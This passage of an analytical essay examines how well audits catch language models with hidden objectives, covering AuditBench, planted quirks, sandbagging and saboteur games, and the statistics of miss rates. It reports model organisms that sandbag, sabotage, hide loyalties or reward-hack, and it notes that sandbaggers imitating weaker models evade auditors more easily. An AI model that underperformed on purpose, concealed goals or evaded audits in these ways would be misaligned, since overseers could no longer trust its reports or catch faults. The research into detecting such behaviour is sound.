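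A correct finding is less useful when it comes with many wrong ones. Anthropic's 2025 project also produced an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, looking for anything of concern. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. If an auditor says that the travel assistant favours Corvane and adds nine other accusations, someone has to investigate all ten.

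A grader can make the opposite mistake and give no credit for a true discovery. In the first version of *AuditBench*, 11.2% of the training pairs for the KTO models mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's. Some of these models learned to write the user's reply after finishing their own answer. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this when they scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found it in about a fifth of them. An agent that reported this behavior would have described a real fault and still failed the audit. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. The success rate with chat alone was about 37% in the version they published in March 2026 and is 35.5% in the newest version.

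Some of the clearest evidence on grading and false alarms comes from Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They trained ordinary copies of Llama on answers from *AuditBench* models, hoping that the copies would pick up the hidden quirk more readily than the habit of concealing it. They then showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a random selection of a model's answers and, without giving it a list of possible quirks, asked it to describe the model's quirk or conclude that there was none.

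The researchers tried three sets of instructions for the models under investigation. The most demanding set, which forbade models from denying that they had a goal, made secrets much easier to extract. The original models confessed in 22% of their answers on average under this set, compared with 4% under neutral instructions.

From three answers given under the demanding instructions, the auditor identified at least the topic of the quirk 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the originals. With 20 answers, the rates were 87% and 80%. But when the grader also required the auditor to say how the quirk showed itself, the originals scored higher. With 50 answers, the auditor got it exactly right 49% of the time for the copies and 62% for the originals. For example, it might correctly say that a copy promoted animal welfare but miss that the original withheld information from users who might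 harm animals. A researcher could therefore report either group as easier to audit by choosing how strictly to grade.

These tests gave the copies some advantage, because Prasanna and colleagues saved several versions of each one during training and showed the auditor the version that confessed most often. They could identify that version only because they knew the secret.

They also gave the auditor answers from ordinary Llama, which has no planted quirk. With 50 answers, the auditor concluded there was no hidden quirk in only 53% of cases under the neutral instructions, 49% under instructions that asked the model to be honest, and 8% under the demanding ones. So the instructions that were best at bringing out real secrets also led the auditor to report a secret in about nine out of ten selections of ordinary Llama's answers.

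Most of these false alarms were about a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which Llama apparently made up when pressed to name one. An experienced auditor might learn to ignore all talk of engagement, but could then overlook one of the *AuditBench* behaviours, a secret wish for users to become emotionally attached. In another check, Prasanna and colleagues trained a copy on the answers of a harmless model and had a judge compare what it said with all 14 quirks. For 12 of them, the judge found a confession in at most 1.5% of answers at any stage of training, but the rate reached 16.5% for emotional attachment and self-promotion.

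### Comparing an auditor with itself

The standard remedy for most of these problems is to report how much better the same auditor does with the tool than without it. AI agents suit this comparison because they can start afresh as often as researchers like, while people who have finished an auditing game know the answer and can't play it again. If agents with and without the tool have the same number of attempts, the same limit of ten guesses and the same grader, a difference in their success is much more likely to come from the tool.

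Uplift is also useful when success rates are not comparable across studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different auditor and different software from Anthropic's 2025 project, so their success rates of 12% to 15% with an NLA should not be compared with the earlier 13%. Comparing them with the success rates of their own agents that had no NLA is much more informative.

Even there, the choice of grader matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the 2025 grader gave too little credit to reports that established the objective from the model's internals instead of its training data. They added a clause to credit such evidence, adjusted the grader until it agreed with two researchers on 22 reports, and then made no further changes. The new clause seems reasonable, since the old rule was failing correct reports. But it can only help agents that have a way to look inside the model,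 so the uplift depends partly on whether one accepts the clause.

Uplift also depends on how much room there is to improve. The agent in *AuditBench* found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, so no tool could add more than about 6 percentage points. Even an excellent tool would look nearly useless on a set of behaviours like that. The agent's other tools matter too. For example, the NLA added nothing when the agent could search only the first stage of the training data. A stronger auditor could increase uplift by making sense of the programming feature that Haiku failed to follow up, or reduce it by finding the behaviour without any features.

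A positive uplift doesn't show that a tool worked by revealing the model's internals. The SAE trained on the invented documents improved an agent's chances, but a search engine for the same documents might have done so too. To find out whether the SAE adds anything beyond search, researchers would have to compare an agent that has the SAE with one that has a good search engine and the same data. For *AuditBench*, a fair comparison would give the alternative to a white-box tool an auxiliary model and just as much output to read. Researchers could then attribute any remaining advantage to interpretability.

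Uplift in discoveries also doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose a new tool raises the share of harmful models that auditors flag from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of harmless models they flag from 10% to 40%. A clean report multiplied the odds that a model is harmful by 0.6 / 0.9 before the tool and multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6 with it, which is two thirds in both cases. The developer has gained 20 percentage points of uplift, but a clean report is no better evidence that a model is harmless. A flag is much weaker evidence of harm, because auditors used to be four times as likely to flag a harmful model as a harmless one and are now only one and a half times as likely.

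*AuditBench* can't detect this kind of trade, because all its models have a planted behaviour and the agent knows it. Researchers would also need to run the agent on harmless models, with and without the tool, and not tell the agent which kind of model it had. Treutlein and colleagues included harmless models in their audit of the three saboteurs, but only two, so even a large increase in false alarms could easily go unnoticed.

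## Whether success on planted objectives carries over to unplanted ones

Adding harmless models to a benchmark would show whether a tool helps an auditor tell good models from bad ones. But researchers would still have planted the objectives in the bad models, whereas developers worry about objectives that a model picks up in ordinary training. If planting an objective makes it unusually easy to read, a tool could do well in audits but fail on the models that companies release.

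Researchers usually plant an objective by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Fine-tuning is narrow when all the examples concern one subject. Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out in *narrow finetuning is different* that leading AI companies train their models on text from across the internet and then on a diverse mixture of tasks. Narrow examples don't test most of what a model does, so its other behaviour can change in odd ways without training penalising the change.

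### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even while it reads about something else. Their method needs both the fine-tuned model and the original:

1. Both models read 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and the researchers record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each.
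2. At each of the five positions, they compute *δ* = average of (*h* after fine-tuning − *h* before fine-tuning).
3. They turn *δ* into words by inserting it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat whatever word it receives. They also add a multiple of *δ* to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the model's special subject, depending on the group of models. Few random web pages concern that subject, so *δ* should reveal little about it if fine-tuning had affected only how the model handles it. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. Its top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and with *δ* added, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist began with "a cozy cat coffee".

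The researchers tested 33 models. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some gave dangerous advice, and some were hiding a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 received the method's results and could put five prompts to each model. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without those results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions slightly by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along *δ* and replaced it with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the three, so the constant signal had been doing some harm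 there. (The third model had changed so much that the result was hard to interpret.)

Broad training on the varied data that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. When the researchers compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before that chat training, the agent still did about as well, so the narrow subject of the fine-tuning stood out even against a much larger change.

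Suppose a researcher plants the travel assistant's loyalty by training it on thousands of documents about Corvane. The assistant's activations might then shift towards airline-related concepts even on unrelated text, such as the opening of a gardening column. An auditor could find the objective from that shift without learning anything about how the assistant ranks flights. A loyalty that arose from a few biased examples among millions would probably not cause the same shift.

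An obvious remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added varying amounts of web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces substantially, and at equal amounts no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the fine-tuning. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model, where the traces had also faded fastest.

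Narrow training can leave a concentrated mark on a model's weights as well as its activations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that takes the change in a model's weights and keeps only its strongest direction. The method made auditors considerably more successful on the *AuditBench* models trained on documents but barely helped on those trained on conversations. The mark that makes a planted objective easy to find may therefore depend on how the objective was planted.

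### The same quirk, planted in seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method matters. They planted each of three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, producing 61 models in all. The quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

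Six of their seven methods fine-tune a finished model on example conversations, invented documents, or pairs of answers from which the model learns to prefer the one with the quirk. Each type of data is used either alone or mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data. The seventh method, integrated training, is closer to how a company might introduce a quirk by accident. The researchers took a stage of OLMo's original training that used about 378,000 pairs of answers, altered or added pairs amounting to less than 2.5% of the total, and reran the whole stage.

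A model that shows its quirk more often is presumably easier to catch, whatever the training method. The researchers therefore adjusted the amount of training and the training settings until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on test prompts. *AuditBench* did not match its models in this way, so some of the differences between its four groups may come from how strongly the models show their behaviours.

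Even with this control, the versions differed enormously in how readable they were. The table shows the submarine quirk in OLMo. Its last column comes from the logit lens, a simple tool that converts activations into probabilities for words. The researchers applied it to the difference between each model and the original, and added up the probability on words related to the quirk. (They left out the two document-trained versions because an auditor could spot the quirk too easily in ordinary conversation.)

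| Training method | Brings up submarines on military prompts | Probability on related words, final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Pairs of answers, mixed with ordinary data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Pairs of answers alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed with ordinary data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The model from integrated training mentioned submarines most often, but its reading was about a twentieth of the highest. The ranking also changed between layers. One layer earlier, the model trained only on conversations had the lowest reading of the five, about 0.003. When the researchers applied the logit lens at the final layer without subtracting the original model, no version scored above about 0.00001.

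Results also varied with the quirk, the base model and the source of the training data. Shuffling the data made little difference, at least for the baking quirk, so chance during training probably doesn't explain the variation. The most consistent pattern was that integrated training produced the least or second least readable model under activation oracles and steering in nearly every comparison.

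The researchers also used distillation to train 96 "students", each on answers written by a model that already had one of the quirks. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher and ended up with the quirk at a similar strength. An investigator that used activation oracles and did not know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time in the 61 models and 16.3% of the time in their students. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students of models trained on pairs of answers.

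One possible reason is that a student learns from a teacher's everyday answers and never sees the strange documents or stilted examples that gave the teacher its quirk. (When Prasanna and colleagues distilled *AuditBench* models, the copies confessed more readily than the originals. Distillation may therefore make a secret harder to read from the inside and easier to get out in conversation, although the two studies used very different models.)

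Mixing in ordinary data did not reliably make models harder to interpret. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered the investigator's accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and left it about the same in four. Minder and colleagues had found a clear drop, but they tested mixing only on document-trained models and did not hold the strength of the false beliefs constant, so some of the drop may have come from planting the facts less firmly.

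Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give reasons to doubt that artificial models are always too easy, so a discovery rate on them may not be an upper limit. They re-examined 19 of the *Lottery* models and measured how much of the base model's general ability each had kept. Models that had kept more of it had quirks that were more readable with the logit lens (a correlation of 0.76). Crude training can apparently damage a model so much that its quirk becomes harder to read.

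Wang and colleagues also planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as a tendency to choose a low dose when the patient is Asian. These models had almost no readable trace on unrelated text, even when trained without any ordinary data. When an agent audited 163 of them, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, and general ability is only a rough measure of how realistic a model is.

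To make such models more realistic, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × fine-tuned weights

In one model with an age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong. As *q* fell further, the model recovered most of its lost medical accuracy, but below some point the bias became too weak to study.

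The *Lottery* models are tiny by current standards and their quirks are trivial, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. But if a success rate doesn't carry over from one way of planting the submarine quirk to another, we have little reason to expect it to carry over to an objective that nobody planted. Integrated training and distillation suggest that success rates from ordinary fine-tuning are usually too optimistic, but the results on damaged models mean that a developer cannot assume that they are.

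### Behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers can also test tools on ordinary models, provided they have some other way to find out why a model behaves as it does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, do this by editing prompts. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. An ordinary model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
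2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them.
3. The same model, acting as an agent, proposes possible causes and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the ordinary model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour appears.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

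In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

The programmer's names were misleading, since `max` isn't the maximum. The agent suspected that Gemma was relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, so it replaced them with `a` and `b` and changed nothing else. The error rate fell from 26 out of 30 answers to 1 out of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also produced the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it.

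Karvonen and colleagues then turned the experiments into a test for interpretability tools. A second AI model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 points. The researchers kept only clear cases, where the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. A predictor should give the `randomNum` edit a high probability.

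Some predictors had only the conversation. Others also had up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations (an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE). The researchers chose these tools because all three had helped in earlier audits of planted objectives.

The table gives results on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that matters than to a randomly chosen edit that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

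| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools also did not help Opus on Qwen3-8B. The researchers allowed more tool calls, returned more output from each, and had another AI model spend a night trying to improve the instructions, but none of this helped.

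The predictors did make some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot write text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user said the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma was distinguishing models that can write from those that cannot, so Opus correctly lowered its estimated probability of a change from 50% to 25%.

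In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that nobody had mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus concluded that Gemma had thought of the name itself, so it lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the default would make a difference. The estimate went from 56% to 32%, which was the wrong direction.

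To see what was missing, Karvonen and colleagues took 479 edits that had changed Gemma's behaviour and searched the NLA descriptions that Opus had requested. The descriptions almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 edits (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the conversation raised the figure only to 1.2%, so the problem was not just where Opus had looked. Vaguer clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation.

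### Whether a hidden aim would look like a quirk or a mistake

Karvonen and colleagues think the same kinds of tool helped with planted objectives because an auditor of a planted model can look for anything that doesn't belong. If a model's activations represent the moon while a user is asking about pasta, the moon is probably the secret. The cause of the `randomNum` error, however, is in the prompt. Any reader of the code would expect Gemma to represent the names `max` and `min`, so a tool that detects them still doesn't show the auditor whether they matter.

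The study covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let predictors edit the prompt or alter activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Auditors have no such restriction. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a signal for recognising tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour reappeared, and nobody had planted either the signal or the behaviour. Tools that trace connections between features might also do better, since the NLA descriptions lacked a connection. The results count against relying on activation reading alone, but they are much weaker evidence about interpretability in general.

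Every behaviour in the study also has a cause that someone can find by editing a prompt. Interpretability tools are most useful when this isn't possible, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is only a proxy for such cases, but they consider failing it a bad sign. That seems reasonable, because a tool that cannot help explain a misread function needs other evidence in its favour before anyone relies on it where nobody can check the answer.

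Researchers can try to build a test for the harder cases by returning to planting. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model with a marker that indicates whether it thinks it is being tested. The researchers prepare tools on the base model, so that the tools contain no information about the marker's meaning, and then check whether the tools can recover the same state from activations. This gives them a known answer to check against when the model suspects a test without saying so. However, the model is specially trained, so the same doubts about realism apply.

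Probably the best reason for optimism is that a hidden aim might resemble a planted quirk more than a coding mistake. If the travel assistant favours Corvane, something about Corvane has to influence its answer when a customer asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The customer has not mentioned the airline, so an auditor who found it in the activations would have good reason to be suspicious, however the assistant had acquired the preference.

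But planted quirks are easy to find because they are out of place in the conversation and active all the time. An unplanted aim would also be out of place, but it might not always be active, because the constant trace that Minder and colleagues found seems to come from training on a single subject. An auditor might have to ask about flights before there was anything to see. If the aim consisted of many slight preferences and no distinct idea of Corvane, nothing might look out of place even then.

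Tools have uncovered the causes of some unplanted behaviours, but these results are less impressive because models could often guess the causes from a description of the behaviour alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate four puzzles in Claude models, including one where a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The cause was faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described each of the four behaviours to older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. At least 60% of the time, the first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had pointed to.

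The NLA may have helped to establish which guess about the cause was right, which is a separate task from producing the guesses. The exercise also started from behaviour that someone had already noticed. With a hidden objective, an auditor may have no odd behaviour to describe, and so nothing to ask another model to explain. Scanning many conversations for concepts that don't belong could still be useful, but the test with edited prompts did not examine that.

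### Whether coverage avoids the problem

Coverage seems to have an advantage here, because developers can compute FVE on the model they want to release. FVE is also largely unaffected by the trace that narrow training leaves, because it measures variation around the average activation, and a trace that shifts every activation by the same amount changes only the average.

This solves only part of the problem. Researchers have no ordinary models whose objectives they already know, so they can't measure how an ordinary model's FVE relates to an auditor's chance of noticing a harmful objective in it. They could measure this relationship on planted models, but they would then have to assume that it holds for unplanted ones. A developer who relies on discovery rates has to make the same kind of assumption.

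Edited prompts provide right answers on ordinary models, though to a different question. The results are not encouraging for coverage, because the SAEs and NLAs that failed to help had learned to reconstruct activations. An activation can contain the names `max` and `min` and the mistaken range, and a tool can reconstruct it well from a description that includes both but omits the causal link between them. Scores for circuits and attribution graphs are closer to what the predictors needed, because they measure how much of the computation an explanation accounts for.

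Researchers could test this by giving a predictor several versions of the same NLA with different FVEs, or several attribution graphs with different completeness scores, and checking whether predictions improve as the scores rise. A clear improvement would be the first good evidence that coverage makes explanations of ordinary models more useful. But that evidence would apply to behaviour that someone has noticed and can change by editing a prompt, and a well-hidden objective might go unnoticed and might not respond to such edits.

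## How little a handful of audits can establish

Developers who rely on a discovery rate must estimate it from a sample of audits, and most samples so far are tiny. Three of the four human teams in the 2025 game found the objective, and Bowman caught three saboteurs out of three. Even if planted objectives perfectly represented unplanted ones, results like these would leave the true rates very uncertain.

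### Three successes in four

Suppose that an auditing method succeeds with some fixed probability *p*, and that the audits are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of success in another. Three successes in four could come from a mediocre method with some luck or from an excellent one that happened to fail once. A 95% confidence interval contains the values of *p* that don't make the result too surprising. The exact version leaves out a low value if it would produce three or more successes less than 2.5% of the time, and a high value if it would produce three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. The two ends of the interval solve

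4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.19

1 − *p*⁴ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.99

The interval therefore runs from about 19% to 99%. The method might fail four times in five, or hardly ever.

Many researchers use a simpler formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (the averages of large samples follow a bell curve):

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / *n*)

For three successes in four, this formula gives 33% to 117%. For three in three, it gives exactly 100%, with no margin of error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known success rates. Its margins were usually far too narrow for small samples, and even with 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts from the assumption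 that every rate is equally likely. For three successes in four, the Wilson interval is 30% to 95% and the Bayesian interval is 28% to 95%. Both are narrower than the exact interval, which is designed to err on the wide side, but they would be little more useful to a developer.

All these intervals assume four independent audits of the same kind, which the 2025 game didn't provide. The losing team had less access than the winning teams, and all four audited the same model. Their results give some idea of how much auditors differ, but the game tested only one hidden objective. Another 96 teams would have given a precise estimate of how often teams find that objective, but wouldn't have shown how often they find others.

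### Audits without a miss

When auditors report that they found nothing, the developer needs to know their miss rate *m*, the share of hidden objectives that they fail to find. If audits are independent, the chance of *n* in a row without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate still compatible with such a run is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

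For Bowman's three saboteurs, this is 63%. In other words, an auditor who misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about one time in 20. To find out how many audits a developer needs for a given miss rate, the formula can be rearranged:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*)

A bound of 5% requires 59 audits without a miss, and a bound of 1% requires 299. If the auditors missed one objective in 59, the bound would rise to about 8%.

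The same formula applies to false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models, and Bowman flagged neither, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%. Picking three of the five models at random would identify all three saboteurs one time in ten. Luck is an implausible explanation, because Bowman had read transcripts of blatant sabotage. But the transcripts are evidence about these three saboteurs, so they don't narrow the range for others.

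Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of tests with no misses in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already had the behaviour to pick it up faster than one that didn't. They tested the method on seven *AuditBench* models, in versions built from Qwen3-14B, and it distinguished all seven from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Seven successes in seven are still consistent with a miss rate as high as 35%. The researchers repeated the training five times for each model, which makes each result more reliable, but the sample is still only seven models.

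The 35% bound also covers less than a real audit would need. Kane and colleagues selected models that clearly showed their behaviour before the test, and they chose the training examples knowing what each behaviour was. They had only one harmless model for comparison, so the experiment hardly constrains the false-alarm rate. They note that they haven't compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit.

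### What human audits cost

Over both phases of the sandbagging game, the auditors spent 48 person-hours per model. The table applies that figure to longer runs.

| Audits without a miss | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Person-hours at 48 per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 48 |
| 3 | 63% | 144 |
| 14 | 19% | 672 |
| 29 | 10% | 1,392 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,832 |
| 299 | 1% | 14,352 |

At 48 hours per audit, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need about a year and a half for 59 audits and eight years for 299. The time needed depends heavily on the task. Bowman had two hours for five models after an automated auditor had prepared the transcripts, and at that rate 59 audits would take about 24 hours. But his saboteur models acted openly, whereas the sandbagging team got most of its models wrong after 48 hours on each.

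Money wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a person can audit a model blind only once, and anyone who reads the published results can no longer do so. The second phase of the sandbagging game added hours and tools but used the same five models as the first, and the organisers kept the first-phase results from the auditors to preserve the blinding.

A team can also go on to audit new models, as this one had done. Before the main game, Taylor and colleagues ran a practice game with five simpler models. The auditors had 40 person-hours and missed one of the two sandbaggers. But both sides learned from it. The auditors learned their results, and the opposing team learned that a sandbagger is harder to detect if it imitates a weaker model than if it learns from examples of deliberate underperformance. So the two games can't count as repeated measurements of the same thing. With ten models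 and one team, Taylor and colleagues write, "we cannot estimate quantitative detection metrics or provide statistical guarantees."

Their own figures bear this out. The auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase of the main game, and the exact interval for one success in two runs from about 1% to 99%. The false alarms are somewhat more informative. In the first phase the auditors accused all three benign models, and at 95% confidence that puts the false-alarm rate above 37% for models of this kind. So even three audits can be enough to reject a claim that a method rarely accuses harmless models, although they could never have confirmed one. (The opposing team had built some of these models to provoke false alarms, so the rate for ordinary models may be much lower.)

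### Telling two tools apart

To choose between tools, researchers have to detect a difference between two uncertain rates. Suppose that one tool leads auditors to the objective 50% of the time and another 70%. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none. If the rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*, the number of independent audits needed for each tool is about

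*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so each tool needs about 93 audits. At 48 hours per audit, testing two tools would take almost 9,000 hours. Smaller improvements take many more audits to detect because the difference is squared. To tell 50% from 55%, researchers would need about 1,560 audits per tool.

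No human auditing game has come close to these numbers, so a claim that one tool worked better than another in such a game is usually a judgement based on how the auditors used the tools, not a measurement of how much each tool helped. That judgement may still be good, since a team can describe how a tool led it to the answer.

### 896 runs on 14 behaviours

AI agents can repeat an auditing game with no memory of earlier attempts, which makes it much easier to run many audits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 audits for each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 in total. If the 896 audits were independent, the 35.5% success rate for audits using only chat would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

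But those audits cover only 14 behaviours, with 64 runs on each. With chat alone, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of its 64 runs and the tendency to defer to users in 17. If every run had the same 35.5% chance of success, a behaviour would have about 23 successes, give or take 4, so luck can't explain a count of 60. Some behaviours are easier to find than others, and after a dozen runs on an easy one, another success adds little information.

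Statisticians call this clustering. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examines a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that understands a passage tends to get several of its questions right, and allowing for this made the standard error of the average score about three times as large as the simple formula suggested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the real margins of error would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

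If *k* runs share each behaviour and the correlation between two runs on the same behaviour is *ρ*, then *n* runs are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose *ρ* is 0.3 for *AuditBench*. This would mean that success rates for different behaviours typically lie about 26 points from the average, which seems plausible given rates of 94% and 27%. The 896 runs are then worth 896 / 19.9, or about 45 independent audits, and the margin grows from 3 points to 14.

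More runs would hardly help, because the effective sample is already 45 with 64 runs per behaviour and would be only 14 / 0.3, or about 47, with infinitely many. To get the margin down to 5 points with 64 runs each, researchers would need about 110 behaviours. The correlation of 0.3 is assumed, but Sheshadri and colleagues publish the results for every model and tool, so anyone could estimate the real value. Even the 14-point margin may be too narrow, because Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for clustering also understates margins when data are scarce.

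The smaller margin, 3 points, applies to how well this agent does on these 14 behaviours. A developer wants to know how well it would do on hidden behaviours more generally, and for that purpose the benchmark is closer to 14 observations than to 896.

Comparisons between tools are in better shape, because every tool faces the same models. If a behaviour is hard to find with either tool, it lowers both success rates and has little effect on the difference. Miller gives the formula:

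SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates, and *r* is the correlation between the tools' results. The best tool in *AuditBench* beat chat alone by 22.5 points, 58.0% to 35.5%. With *ρ* at 0.3 for both, the margin of error on this difference would be 20 points if *r* were 0, 14 if it were 0.5, and 9 if it were 0.8. The improvement is probably real in all three cases, but its size is uncertain.

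Pairing helps less when tools succeed on different behaviours. The Petri summaries helped the agent with some behaviours and hurt it with others, lowering its overall success rate only from 35.5% to 30.9%. The average of such gains and losses depends heavily on which behaviours the researchers included, and repeating the runs wouldn't change that.

A large improvement on a single model can be due to luck. In *AuditBench*, SAEs raised the agent's successes on one model from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. Luck alone would produce an improvement this large less than 1% of the time. But *AuditBench* has 672 combinations of a model and an added tool, so as many as five such improvements could appear by luck, and readers tend to notice the most striking results first.

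A margin of error calculated from repeated audits doesn't include the effect of anything all the audits share, such as the resources given to the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, meaning the use of unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. They scored the behaviour in each audit from 1 to 10 and generally ran 20 audits for each set-up. Giving the auditor records of the audited model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average score in all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average in one pairing from 4.8 to 1.3.

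The benchmark's abstract, without any records, produced most of the increase. A researcher who tried only one set-up could run it a thousand times and report a precise average without learning that a paragraph of extra context would have changed it. Slater and colleagues were looking for a behaviour they had named in advance, so their results don't show how much extra context would change a discovery rate. But what an investigator agent finds also depends on what its instructions lead it to try.

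### Whether coverage is better off

Coverage has few of these problems, because researchers can average a reconstruction score over thousands of passages on the very model the developer wants to release. Passages from the same source resemble each other, so researchers still have to account for clustering, but they can easily add more text and don't need to be blinded to it.

The developer wants to know how likely a harmful objective is to escape notice. Even a very precise reconstruction score doesn't estimate that likelihood, because it measures something else.

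Turning coverage into a miss rate would take audits. Suppose the correlation between tools' FVE and their discovery rates were 0.5. Researchers would need about 29 tools for an 80% chance of detecting it, even if they knew every discovery rate exactly. They would need more tools if each rate came from only 45 effective audits. AI agents could probably run that many audits, but people couldn't. Until someone does, a developer who reports coverage avoids the problem of small samples only by not estimating a miss rate.

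### Objectives outside the sample

So far the calculations have treated the planted objectives as random draws from all the objectives that matter. Pollsters can draw names at random from a list of voters, but nobody has a list of the harmful objectives that a future model might acquire. Researchers instead plant the ones they can think of, using the available training methods.

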